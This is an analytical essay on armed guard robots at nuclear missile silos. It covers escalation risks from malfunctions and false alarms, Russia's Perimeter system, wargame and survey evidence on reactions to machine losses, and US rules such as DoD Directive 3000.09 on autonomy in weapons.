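A guard system could also cause alarm by failing. Suppose the control room loses contact with the cameras and guns at several silos. Saboteurs would want to disable them, as Hamas did when it attacked the guns on the Gaza barrier, so the base reports possible sabotage. Leaders who already expect an attack think it has begun, so they raise the alert level and send mobile launchers into the forest. The rival's satellites detect the movement. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to strike back. The rival may therefore raise its own alert level, which would seem to confirm the leaders' original fear.

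A malfunction would have to affect several sites at once, not just one camera, to raise the risk of escalation. Robots make that more likely than human guards do, because identical machines can share a fault. In 2007, a software problem knocked out navigation and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line. A bad update could cause similar failures in armed robots across a missile field.

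The risk of escalation would also depend on which mistake a state fears more. Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about believing in a false one, according to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite. Officers with that priority would be quicker to treat a guard robot's silence as sabotage. A state may also misjudge how close its rival is to firing. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes how American officials came to play down the chance of a Soviet pre-emptive strike, although Soviet leaders had not ruled one out. An American move in a crisis could therefore have provoked the strike it was meant to deter.

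However, a calm officer should see that disabling the fence guns would make little sense as the start of a nuclear first strike. Warheads arrive from above, so the attacker would gain almost nothing against the silos and would give up surprise.

Losing contact with the armed robots is more alarming if it looks like part of a wider cyberattack. SIPRI's 2025 paper discusses "entanglement", in which nuclear and conventional forces rely on the same equipment and a state may mistake an attack on one for an attack on the other. A guard network that shared cables, power or computers with the launch network would create this problem on a small scale, because officers who lost contact with the guns would wonder whether they were about to lose the missiles too. It is not publicly known whether Russian bases share equipment in this way.

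### Reports of an attack that isn't happening

False information is more dangerous than no information because it gives commanders something definite to believe. A simple software fault could produce it, for example if robots at three silos mistook deer for people on the same stormy night.

The wording of an alert can make the error worse. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw "launch" and "missile strike" on his screen, but the system had measured only a flash, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. A guard system would create the same risk if it sent "attack repelled" up the chain of command when its sensors had recorded only ten shots and a warm shape that stopped moving.

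Reports can also mislead when officials add them up. During the Cold War, the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and estimate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears, and the results reinforced those fears. A ministry that counted alarms at missile bases as evidence of enemy sabotage could create a similar loop, because bases that feared sabotage would look harder for it and get more alarms.

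Someone could also falsify the information deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues use "catalytic escalation" for cases where a third party sets two states against each other, for instance by using one state's hacked weapons to attack the other. A hacker could not use a silo gun to attack another country, but could make it shoot its own side's guards or make its cameras show intruders who were not there. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, warns that an intelligent adversary could defeat AI systems with a cyberattack or even a simple trick on a sensor. The hacker would still need access to what should be a closed network. The leak of the Yasny building plans shows that Russia can be careless with secrets, but having a building's plans is very different from having access to its computers.

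The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes a similar scenario, in which one state's autonomous weapon accidentally damages another's nuclear forces during a period of high alert, and the damage looks like the start of a pre-emptive attack. A guard robot's gun could damage only its own side's equipment, so no foreign state would be responsible. But the base could be similarly confused until it worked out whose gun had fired.

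This escalation should normally stop when leaders compare the report with data from their missile-warning systems. If they hear that saboteurs are at the silos but satellites and radars detect no incoming missiles, they have time to send a patrol. The Arms Control Association recommends keeping warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. The danger would be greatest if a false missile warning arrived on the same day, because each report would make the other more believable.

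### Would a rival take more liberties with a machine?

A rival that would never risk killing a guard might think it safe to jam or disable a robot to see how the base responds. If only machines stand at the outer fence, the rival might do this repeatedly. Eventually a probe could kill a repair crew or damage a missile, and the state that owns the base would retaliate.

This reasoning applies better to a drone over the open sea than to a gun at a silo. An intruder at the fence is close to a nuclear missile, and a state would treat the approach itself as the offence, regardless of what happened to the gun. People also probe bases that have human guards, and someone may have been doing so at Barksdale, in Louisiana, in 2026, if the leaked briefing is right.

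Robots might discourage probing. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders who regard automation as unpredictable may be less willing to engage in brinkmanship, but those who overrate its reliability may take risks they don't understand. A rival who probed a silo, wrongly sure that its gun needed an operator's approval to fire, would be taking such a risk.

### A shot before anyone can call it off

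During a tense week, leaders may want their forces to do nothing provocative, but an automatic gun follows the same firing rules as in any other week. If a reconnaissance team from the rival's army crosses the line, the gun fires within seconds, before leaders can warn the team, surround it or quietly send it home. By the time they learn of the incident, they already have to explain the deaths of foreign soldiers.

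Engineers call this tight coupling: one event leads directly to the next, with little time for anybody to step in. In an essay published a month after the one on Korea, Velez-Green (2015) warned that autonomous weapons could lead countries into war unexpectedly. This chain of events can occur only if the gun is set to fire by itself, a real opponent is in front of it, and leaders would otherwise have chosen restraint.

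Giving up control of a gun can strengthen deterrence, but only if the adversary knows that nobody can hold the gun back. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can win by tearing out the steering wheel, provided the other driver sees it happen. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state cannot easily demonstrate what its software will do, so it may give up its own flexibility without frightening anyone. Russia has not plainly said that any silo gun can fire automatically. If one can, Russia is risking a loss of control for very little extra deterrence.

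Leaders do not control individual shots by human sentries, who fire under standing rules before any president has time to intervene. The robot therefore removes a sergeant's judgement, which still matters because a sergeant may notice that the men have their hands up. The fear that wars will escalate at machine speed also depends on machines on both sides reacting to each other. At a silo only the defender has them, so people make the next decision after the robot fires and the target falls or retreats.

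### Reasons a guard robot could calm a crisis

Guard robots could protect the missiles and so reduce the pressure to launch them early. Thomas Schelling, whom Horowitz and colleagues quote, wrote in 1960 that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Leaders who trust their missiles to survive can wait when a warning is unclear. An armed robot that stops a raid at the fence also prevents the kind of loss that Russia's 2024 doctrine lists among its conditions for possible nuclear use.

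This benefit is probably small for Russia. An enemy would need 63 successful raids at almost the same moment to disable even half of Russia's silos. Guns at the fence cannot stop incoming warheads, the main threat to the silos. The benefit would be larger for a state with a few launchers at a few bases. SIPRI's 2025 paper names India, North Korea and Pakistan as states with smaller and less varied nuclear forces.

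Leaders may also overestimate how well the guns protect the missiles. Boulanin notes that in nuclear strategy the perception of an enemy's capability matters as much as the capability itself, and a state's view of its own defences probably works in a similar way. A leader who wrongly believed that the guns had made the missiles safe might wait longer in a crisis, which would lower the risk of escalation. But feeling safe from nuclear war can also make states more willing to fight smaller wars, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described as the stability-instability paradox.

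Robots may also reduce the demand for revenge. If saboteurs destroy a robot, there is no dead guard for the public to mourn, and the government can keep the attack quiet while it decides how to respond. Researchers have tested this idea in wargames and surveys, mostly with drones and other machines far from nuclear weapons. The effect is likely to be weaker at a silo, because the public and the generals would care more about the missile than the robot.

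The strongest stabilising argument is that a remote operator can wait. A guard who sees a figure with a rifle has to think about his own life, as the one at Duluth may have done in 1962, but a remote operator does not. A base could order her to hold fire until someone shoots at the robot. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* reports a related argument about autonomous weapons, that machines feel no fear and have no instinct to protect themselves. A hardened silo also makes waiting less risky, since a person with hand tools needs time to damage it.

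How long the operator can wait depends on the gun. With a Dym-2 module and no earlier warning, the operator has about half a minute, but the Kozelsk gun and its radar allow much longer. If a base switches to automatic firing, the operator loses most of this time because the gun's settings then determine how long it waits.

A fixed gun with a short range poses no threat to another country. Velez-Green proposed that states keep defensive robots stationary and limit their range, to show that the robots could not be used for conquest. The silo guns sit in concrete wells and reach only 400 m, so they easily meet both conditions, and a rival has no military reason to build anything in response. Armed patrol vehicles are less reassuring, since an army could load them onto trucks and send them to the front.

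Velez-Green argued mainly that sentry guns could prevent a war by making an attack more likely to fail. He preferred guns with a human on the loop, because operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up with waves of attackers along a 250 km border. That problem is much less serious at a silo, where the likely enemy is a handful of saboteurs. His argument also required a zone where everyone could be presumed an enemy, which a working missile base is not. He conceded that an operator who stopped a malfunctioning gun would probably be too late to save its first victims. Those deaths would be a tragedy but not a strategic disaster on a border, whereas at a missile base in a crisis, the victims could be soldiers whose deaths commanders mistake for an attack.

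### Could a guard incident set off Perimeter?

Reports about Russia's "Dead Hand" make all these chains sound more frightening because they suggest that a machine could launch the missiles once something went wrong. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to trace the huge expansion of a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. Danwatch and its partners, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, linked the bunker to Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure that an order to retaliate would reach the missiles after a nuclear attack. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that sources describe a highly automated system that can bypass the normal chain of command.

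Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, accepts that the building work took place but rejects the idea that Russia revived the Dead Hand system. He says in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* that nobody ever switched it off, and he makes the same point in the headline of *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026).

Experts have disagreed for decades about how automatic Perimeter is. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that it allowed the automatic launch of thousands of warheads if the top commanders were dead. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a less automatic system. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived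 within a set time of between 15 minutes and an hour, authority would pass to officers in a bunker, who would launch rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos while in flight.

In Podvig's account, Perimeter is only the communications part of this. Soviet designers considered letting the command rockets launch automatically, but dropped the idea because they might not be able to stop the process. The rockets fly only on a human order. Russia's wider command system does allow retaliation without the president, but only if the command post has lost contact with the president, the system has detected nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the president has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance.

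The main recent evidence on the other side comes from V. G. Khalin, a retired general, who wrote in 2026 that the bunker was technically capable of an "automatic retaliatory strike". The Ukrainian news site Glavcom says he has worked on the system since the 1970s, so his statement deserves some weight. But "automatic" is as ambiguous here as it is for the guns, and could refer to sending the order rather than deciding to give it. Podvig gives more detail, including why the designers rejected the fully automatic version.

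A guard incident could not meet all three conditions in Podvig's account. Shooting at a silo might cut a cable there, but it would not break the president's link to the command posts or look like a nuclear explosion. Even a truck bomb with a tonne of explosive releases only a hundred-thousandth of the energy of a 100-kiloton warhead, and no radiation. The incident could affect only the advance authorisation, which a nervous president might give after news of raids on several missile bases. The system would still have to detect nuclear explosions before anyone could use that authority.

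The answer is almost the same if Khalin is right, because an automatic system would still wait for signs of a nuclear attack, even though it would remove the last human check after one. The answer would change if a state built a system that looked for other signs. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. If such a system used alarms from missile bases as inputs, a guard gun could directly affect a launch.

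The more realistic danger is a launch on warning, which requires no explosion. According to SIPRI's 2025 paper, Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes if they detect an incoming attack. A president with an unclear missile warning and a report of gunfire at the silos might decide that the warning was real. Perimeter may reduce this danger. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said its purpose was to relieve leaders of the pressure to use their weapons before losing them. Glavcom reports that Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, told the investigators much the same, although the reports of more automation worried him.

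### Counting what else has to go wrong

The chains differ in how many further mistakes must happen before anyone launches a nuclear weapon. The count below starts after the guard system's own fault or shot, except in the last row, where it starts when the base replaces its guards at the outer fence.

| Starting point | What still has to go wrong | Further failures |
|---|---|---|
| The system falsely reports attackers at several silos | Nobody checks in time; leaders believe a first strike has begun; they launch | 3 |
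| Guns at several silos go silent | Nobody finds the fault in time; commanders call it sabotage; leaders believe a first strike has begun; they launch | 4 |
| An automatic gun kills a rival's soldiers | The rival hits back; the gun's owner answers with force; the fighting threatens nuclear forces; someone launches | 4 |
| A gun kills a harmless foreigner | The victim's government thinks it was deliberate, and then the same four steps follow | 5 |
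| Robots replace the guards at the fence | A rival thinks probing is safe; a probe kills people or damages a missile; the state hits back; the rival answers with force; the fighting threatens nuclear forces; someone launches | 6 |

The exact counts depend on where one step ends and the next begins, so the difference between four and five means little, while the difference between three and six is more informative. For example, if each failure had a 1% chance of following the one before, three in a row would happen once in a million such incidents and six in a row once in a trillion. If a crisis raised each chance to 10%, the figures would be one in a thousand and one in a million.

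These chances would probably rise together. Ryabikhin (2019) argues in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that distrust between Russia and NATO increases the risk of an accidental conflict. The same distrust would make officers quicker to suspect sabotage and leaders slower to accept a harmless explanation. False reports also start from much more common events than the other chains do. Bases routinely get unwanted alarms, although rarely at several silos at once, while no silo gun is known to have killed anyone.

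Some evidence about the later steps comes from attacks on Russia's strategic forces. In June 2025, Ukraine destroyed or damaged Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spiderweb, and SIPRI's 2025 paper also mentions strikes on Russia's early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that leaders can hold back even when a report of an attack is true. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. It might have reacted differently if it had suspected the United States.

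A rule that a person must approve every shot would stop the third chain and make the fourth much less likely. It would do little about false reports or silent guns, because both can begin when no gun on the base is firing. A network of unarmed cameras could cause the same trouble.

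## What wargames and survey experiments show

In experiments, military officers respond much more mildly when a rival destroys a machine than when it kills a crew. This restraint would help calm a crisis in which saboteurs had wrecked a guard gun. The finding doesn't cover a gun that kills somebody, and no known experiment has tested that case at a missile base. The nearest evidence comes from wargames about drones and ships, and from surveys about nuclear weapons that launch automatically.

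### A lost drone and a lost crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave seven teams the same crisis but varied whether the aircraft involved had a crew. A fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played a military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

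All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. An army colonel on one of the teams that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests and shows of force. One wanted fighters to escort future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again.

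Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. If exactly three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the probability of random assignment putting all three in the crewed group would have been only 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that an attack on people may provoke a stronger reaction than an attack on a machine, even if nobody dies. By the same logic, a guard gun that shot at a foreign patrol and missed could provoke a stronger reaction than saboteurs who blew up the gun.

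Real cases fit the pattern of states responding less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump pointed out that nobody was aboard.

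But the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and they held back more out of calculation than from a lack of anger. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". Officers might not consider a gun that guards a nuclear missile disposable.

Restraint after each loss could also encourage more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another wargame were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. If destroying a guard robot were a fifth as likely to start a wider fight as killing a guard, but rivals attacked robots five times as often, using robots would not lower the overall risk of a wider fight. Nobody knows either number for missile bases. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes researcher Jonathan Panter's related concern that leaders may take bigger risks when they don't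 personally bear the consequences, but notes that Panter's work lacks real-world examples.

### RAND's crisis in East Asia

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people made every decision about how to respond. Machines had a larger role in a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the main moves later that year.

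In the game, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the move, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

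Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", which agrees with Lin-Greenberg's result. But the game also shows how attacks on machines alone can bring a crisis to that point. Sinking an empty cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft probably seemed low-risk to the Chinese side, but together they led to an attack that killed people.

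RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives less evidence of this and puts more weight on the Americans' failure to understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions. The decision to sink the submarine was also probably a human one, since Japan and the United States left most decisions to people. A rival might have days to consider why the guns at a missile base were behaving differently and still reach the wrong conclusion.

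RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines make the decisions and mostly people are exposed. A remote-controlled gun at an otherwise empty fence resembles the safer combination. An automatic gun at a working missile base is closer to the dangerous one, because software would decide when to fire and patrols and repair crews could be within range. The comparison is loose because RAND was considering what each side exposes to an opposing force, while a guard gun may endanger people on its own side.

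To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode during an exercise, and China only watched. Switching silo guns to automatic would be an even weaker signal, since a rival might not notice.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is a reason to keep some human guards where a rival can see them. It also found that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising an attempt to de-escalate. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) gives the example of a weapon that treats an opponent's restraint as a chance to attack. At a silo, the same fault might cause a gun to keep firing at an intruder who had turned back.

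This evidence is weaker than Lin-Greenberg's because RAND's game had no comparison group. The same players might have escalated to a missile attack without any AI. RAND calls the report exploratory, and the game covered conventional conflict, so it cannot show how a nuclear crisis would have gone.

### When a computer controls the nuclear threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used surveys to study a much more extreme form of delegation, in which machines launch nuclear weapons rather than guard them. The surveys are still relevant because they measure whether handing a decision to a machine makes a threat more believable, and whether people expect the machine to make a deadly mistake.

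In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon, with either Putin or a computer controlling the launch. The first survey had 800 members of the British public, who each read one of the two explicit versions. The second, with about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording and produced mostly similar results. The third had 117 British members of parliament (MPs), who read both explicit versions in random order.

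| Effect of putting a computer in control | British public, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO ignores the warning | 12 points higher | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Willingness to ignore the warning | 20% strongly opposed, up from 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

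The last row is the most relevant to guard robots. Members of the public thought a computer made accidental nuclear use more likely, but MPs did not. The small number of MPs probably doesn't explain this, because the same survey detected a difference of under four points on another question. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a state would do before switching on such a system. The MPs also read both versions, which may have encouraged them to give similar answers, although research cited in the paper found this effect is usually small.

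Both groups' answers may hint at how a government would respond to a claim of malfunction, though they are not evidence of how often automated systems fail. Suppose an automatic gun killed a foreign soldier and its owner blamed a malfunction. If officials in the soldier's country thought about guns as these MPs thought about launch systems, they would see no special reason to believe the claim, even if their voters did.

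The MPs became less willing to defend Estonia but no more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz plausibly suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chosen the safer course. Alternatively, the automated threat may have given them a better excuse for backing down.

In the August article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe these effects as meaningful but modest. They report that automation made the British public over 13 points more likely to believe Russia would carry out its threat. That figure probably comes from the second survey, and it is easy to confuse with the 13-point rise in expected accidents in the first. They also warn that a state might bluff about having an automated system. Survey respondents did not have to consider this possibility,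 because the scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

No agency has publicly confirmed that Russia's silo guns have an automatic setting, so the surveys are a poor argument for one. The stakes are also much lower. A saboteur willing to approach a nuclear missile has presumably already accepted the risk of being shot at.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, in which some groups of officers, officials and academics had a secret way to hack a rival's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that access launched a nuclear attack. Officers who suspected that hackers had disabled their guard cameras would therefore have some reason to fear that a nuclear attack might follow.

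### Who gets the blame

If a guard gun killed a foreigner, the reaction would depend partly on whom people blamed. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that people assigned more blame for breaking a norm than for following it, and that this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In their third study, blaming one party reduced the blame placed on the other. A government might therefore protect its officers by blaming the gun. But the participants were not deciding whether their country should retaliate, and a foreign public could see the gun and the government as one party.

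Other recent experiments also study public opinion rather than escalation. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, surveyed Americans about how much blame drone operators deserve when a mistake kills civilians, and varied how much the machine did by itself. *Algorithmic Aversion* looks at whether worries about accidents, responsibility and dignity affect Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons. Both address the politics of owning such a weapon, which is a different question from how a government would respond to the death of its own soldier.

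*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that earlier experiments relied mostly on American respondents and often used terrorists as targets, which may have made people more approving. Respondents would presumably be less forgiving if an autonomous weapon guarding a silo shot a guard or a repair worker.

### Calmer after a loss, riskier with delegation

Lin-Greenberg found that machines calmed a crisis, while RAND found that they worsened one. These results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Lin-Greenberg changed what the enemy destroyed and left people in charge of the response, whereas RAND's game also let machines choose some of the moves. A state can get the calming effect without the added danger if it puts machines where guards might die and keeps people in charge of firing.

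Both studies found that human deaths make a crisis much worse. Every team that lost a crew recommended strikes. If an automatic gun kills foreign soldiers whom an operator would have spared, the soldiers' government is in the same position as those teams.

A state may get some of the benefit of safety rules even if its rival doesn't agree to them. Breaking Defense reports on a wargame about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles, run by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their machines even if China refused to or cheated. The case for acting alone is probably stronger for a gun guarding a missile site, because it doesn't operate alongside a rival's machines.

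### A test nobody has run

No wargame or survey experiment has used a scenario in which a guard robot kills someone at a missile base. Research on armed ground robots has addressed other questions. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) used a modified tabletop game to study how well remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would fight, but not whether the vehicles would start or widen a war.

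Researchers could fairly easily adapt Lin-Greenberg's method to armed robots at missile sites. Teams of officers and officials would play a government whose soldier has been shot dead at the fence of a rival's silo during a tense week. One group of teams would learn that a human sentry fired, another that an operator fired a remote-controlled gun, and a third that the gun fired automatically. The rival would tell every team that the shooting was a mistake. Researchers would record whether the teams believed this and how they responded, on a scale from a private protest to a military strike. Using fictional countries would let officers take part without revealing secrets.

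Finding enough players would be hard. If 60% of teams retaliated after one kind of shooting and 30% after another, a study would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four players to a team, three groups would require 504 people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts, enough for only 26 such teams. A practical study would probably follow Lin-Greenberg and use a few games to learn how people reason and a larger survey to measure the effect. It would also need players from outside the United States, ideally including some from India and Pakistan, where a border crisis could make such a death more dangerous.

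A second game should put the players on the side that owns the missiles. They would be told that gunfire at one silo had killed a patrol and that two others had stopped answering. Half the teams would receive an alert reading "attack repelled", and the other half would receive only the sensor data. The game would mainly measure whether a team sent someone to look before raising the alert level of its nuclear forces.

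## Laws, directives and international pledges on human control

The rules on autonomous weapons mostly cover war, and the nuclear pledges on human control cover the decision to launch, so neither quite fits an automatic gun guarding a missile silo. The peacetime law on when a guard may shoot fits best, but diplomats narrowed the UN's draft text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, and the narrower text leaves out this law.

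### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

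The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find them, track them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A gun with a human in the loop is therefore semi-autonomous, and one with a human on the loop is autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. By the same logic, she could select four men she sees cutting a fence and let the software time the shots, but she could not select "anyone inside the fence", because that is a general class of targets rather than a specific group.

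Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops can use it. This applies even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. The Air Force would therefore need approval for a gun with an autonomous mode even if it promised to keep that mode switched off. It would also need approval to add such a mode to the remote guns it already has at F.E. Warren.

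A gun that selects and shoots intruders by itself needs the senior review wherever it is placed, including at a missile silo. Some weapons are exempt, and the exemption closest to silo defence covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, including the static defence of "installations with personnel". Materiel means equipment, so the exemption covers shooting at drones but not at people. The 2012 version stated this limit more directly, ruling out the selection of humans as targets.

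Drones over a silo are a harder case, because normally nobody works there. The exemption fits if the "installation" is the whole missile base, but if it is only the silo, the exemption applies only when a maintenance crew is inside. The directive's glossary doesn't define "installation", but its flow chart refers to installations "with onboard personnel", which suggests that the drafters meant people at the place under attack. A lawyer might still argue that a gun at the silo is protecting the launch crew several miles away, since the exemption allows the weapon to stand somewhere other than the installation it defends, but a small drone over a silo hardly threatens that crew.

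| Target of an operator-supervised automatic gun | Materiel? | Personnel at the site? | Exempt from senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on foot, at any site | No | Varies | No |
| Attacking drone at a staffed guard building | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Attacking drone at an empty silo | Yes | Depends on what "installation" means | Arguable |
| Truck with a driver, at a staffed guard building | The truck is, the driver is not | Yes | Doubtful |

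The exemption affects only who has to approve the weapon. An exempt gun still has to go through testing and a legal review, and guns without an exemption can still be approved. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* contains language requiring the defense secretary to report such waivers.

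Directive 3000.09 also applies only within the Department of Defense. The remote guns at Y-12 belong to the Department of Energy, which has its own standard for them. If that department wanted to automate them, the directive would not require the Pentagon to review the change.

### The 2026 rewrite

This wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version is publicly known as of early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

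The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop, so an automatic silo gun with a soldier watching it could meet the definition. With a short-range gun, however, the soldier might not be able to intervene before it killed the first intruder.

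A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the danger of a hurried rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update that tightens the definitions, since people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". For armed robots guarding silos, defining "installation" would be a useful first step.

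Another Pentagon document, a targeting manual approved in April 2026, suggests that the department expects to give machines more freedom. Bloomberg reporters saw the manual, which describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the story, also quotes a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The manual is about choosing targets in war, so it doesn't change the rules for guards, but it makes it harder to assume that the next version of the directive will be stricter.

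### When may a guard shoot?

Separate rules govern when American guards may fire an approved weapon at a person in peacetime. The Department of Energy's regulation, in Title 10, Part 1047 of the Code of Federal Regulations, permits deadly force only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or a guard cannot reasonably use them. One accepted reason is that deadly force reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorised control of a nuclear weapon. The guard must first give a warning if feasible, and may not fire warning shots. Pentagon Directive 5210.56, which covers Air Force guards, similarly allows deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets vital to national security, including nuclear weapons.

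These rules give guards more latitude than police usually have, because the intruder need not be threatening anyone's life at that moment. But somebody must reasonably judge that shooting the intruder is necessary to protect the weapon, and crossing a fence is not enough on its own to justify it.

An automatic gun cannot make that judgement, so the officer who set the conditions for firing would have to make it, believing in advance that anyone who met them would be a saboteur. Experience in the missile fields gives little support for that belief. The lieutenant in Wyoming who dealt with more than 300 alerts in five years never saw a human threat. The belief would be more reasonable if the conditions were stricter, for example if the person had to have passed two fences, ignored a warning and started work on the silo door. But a maintenance crew that missed the warning because of a broken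 loudspeaker might still meet all of these conditions.

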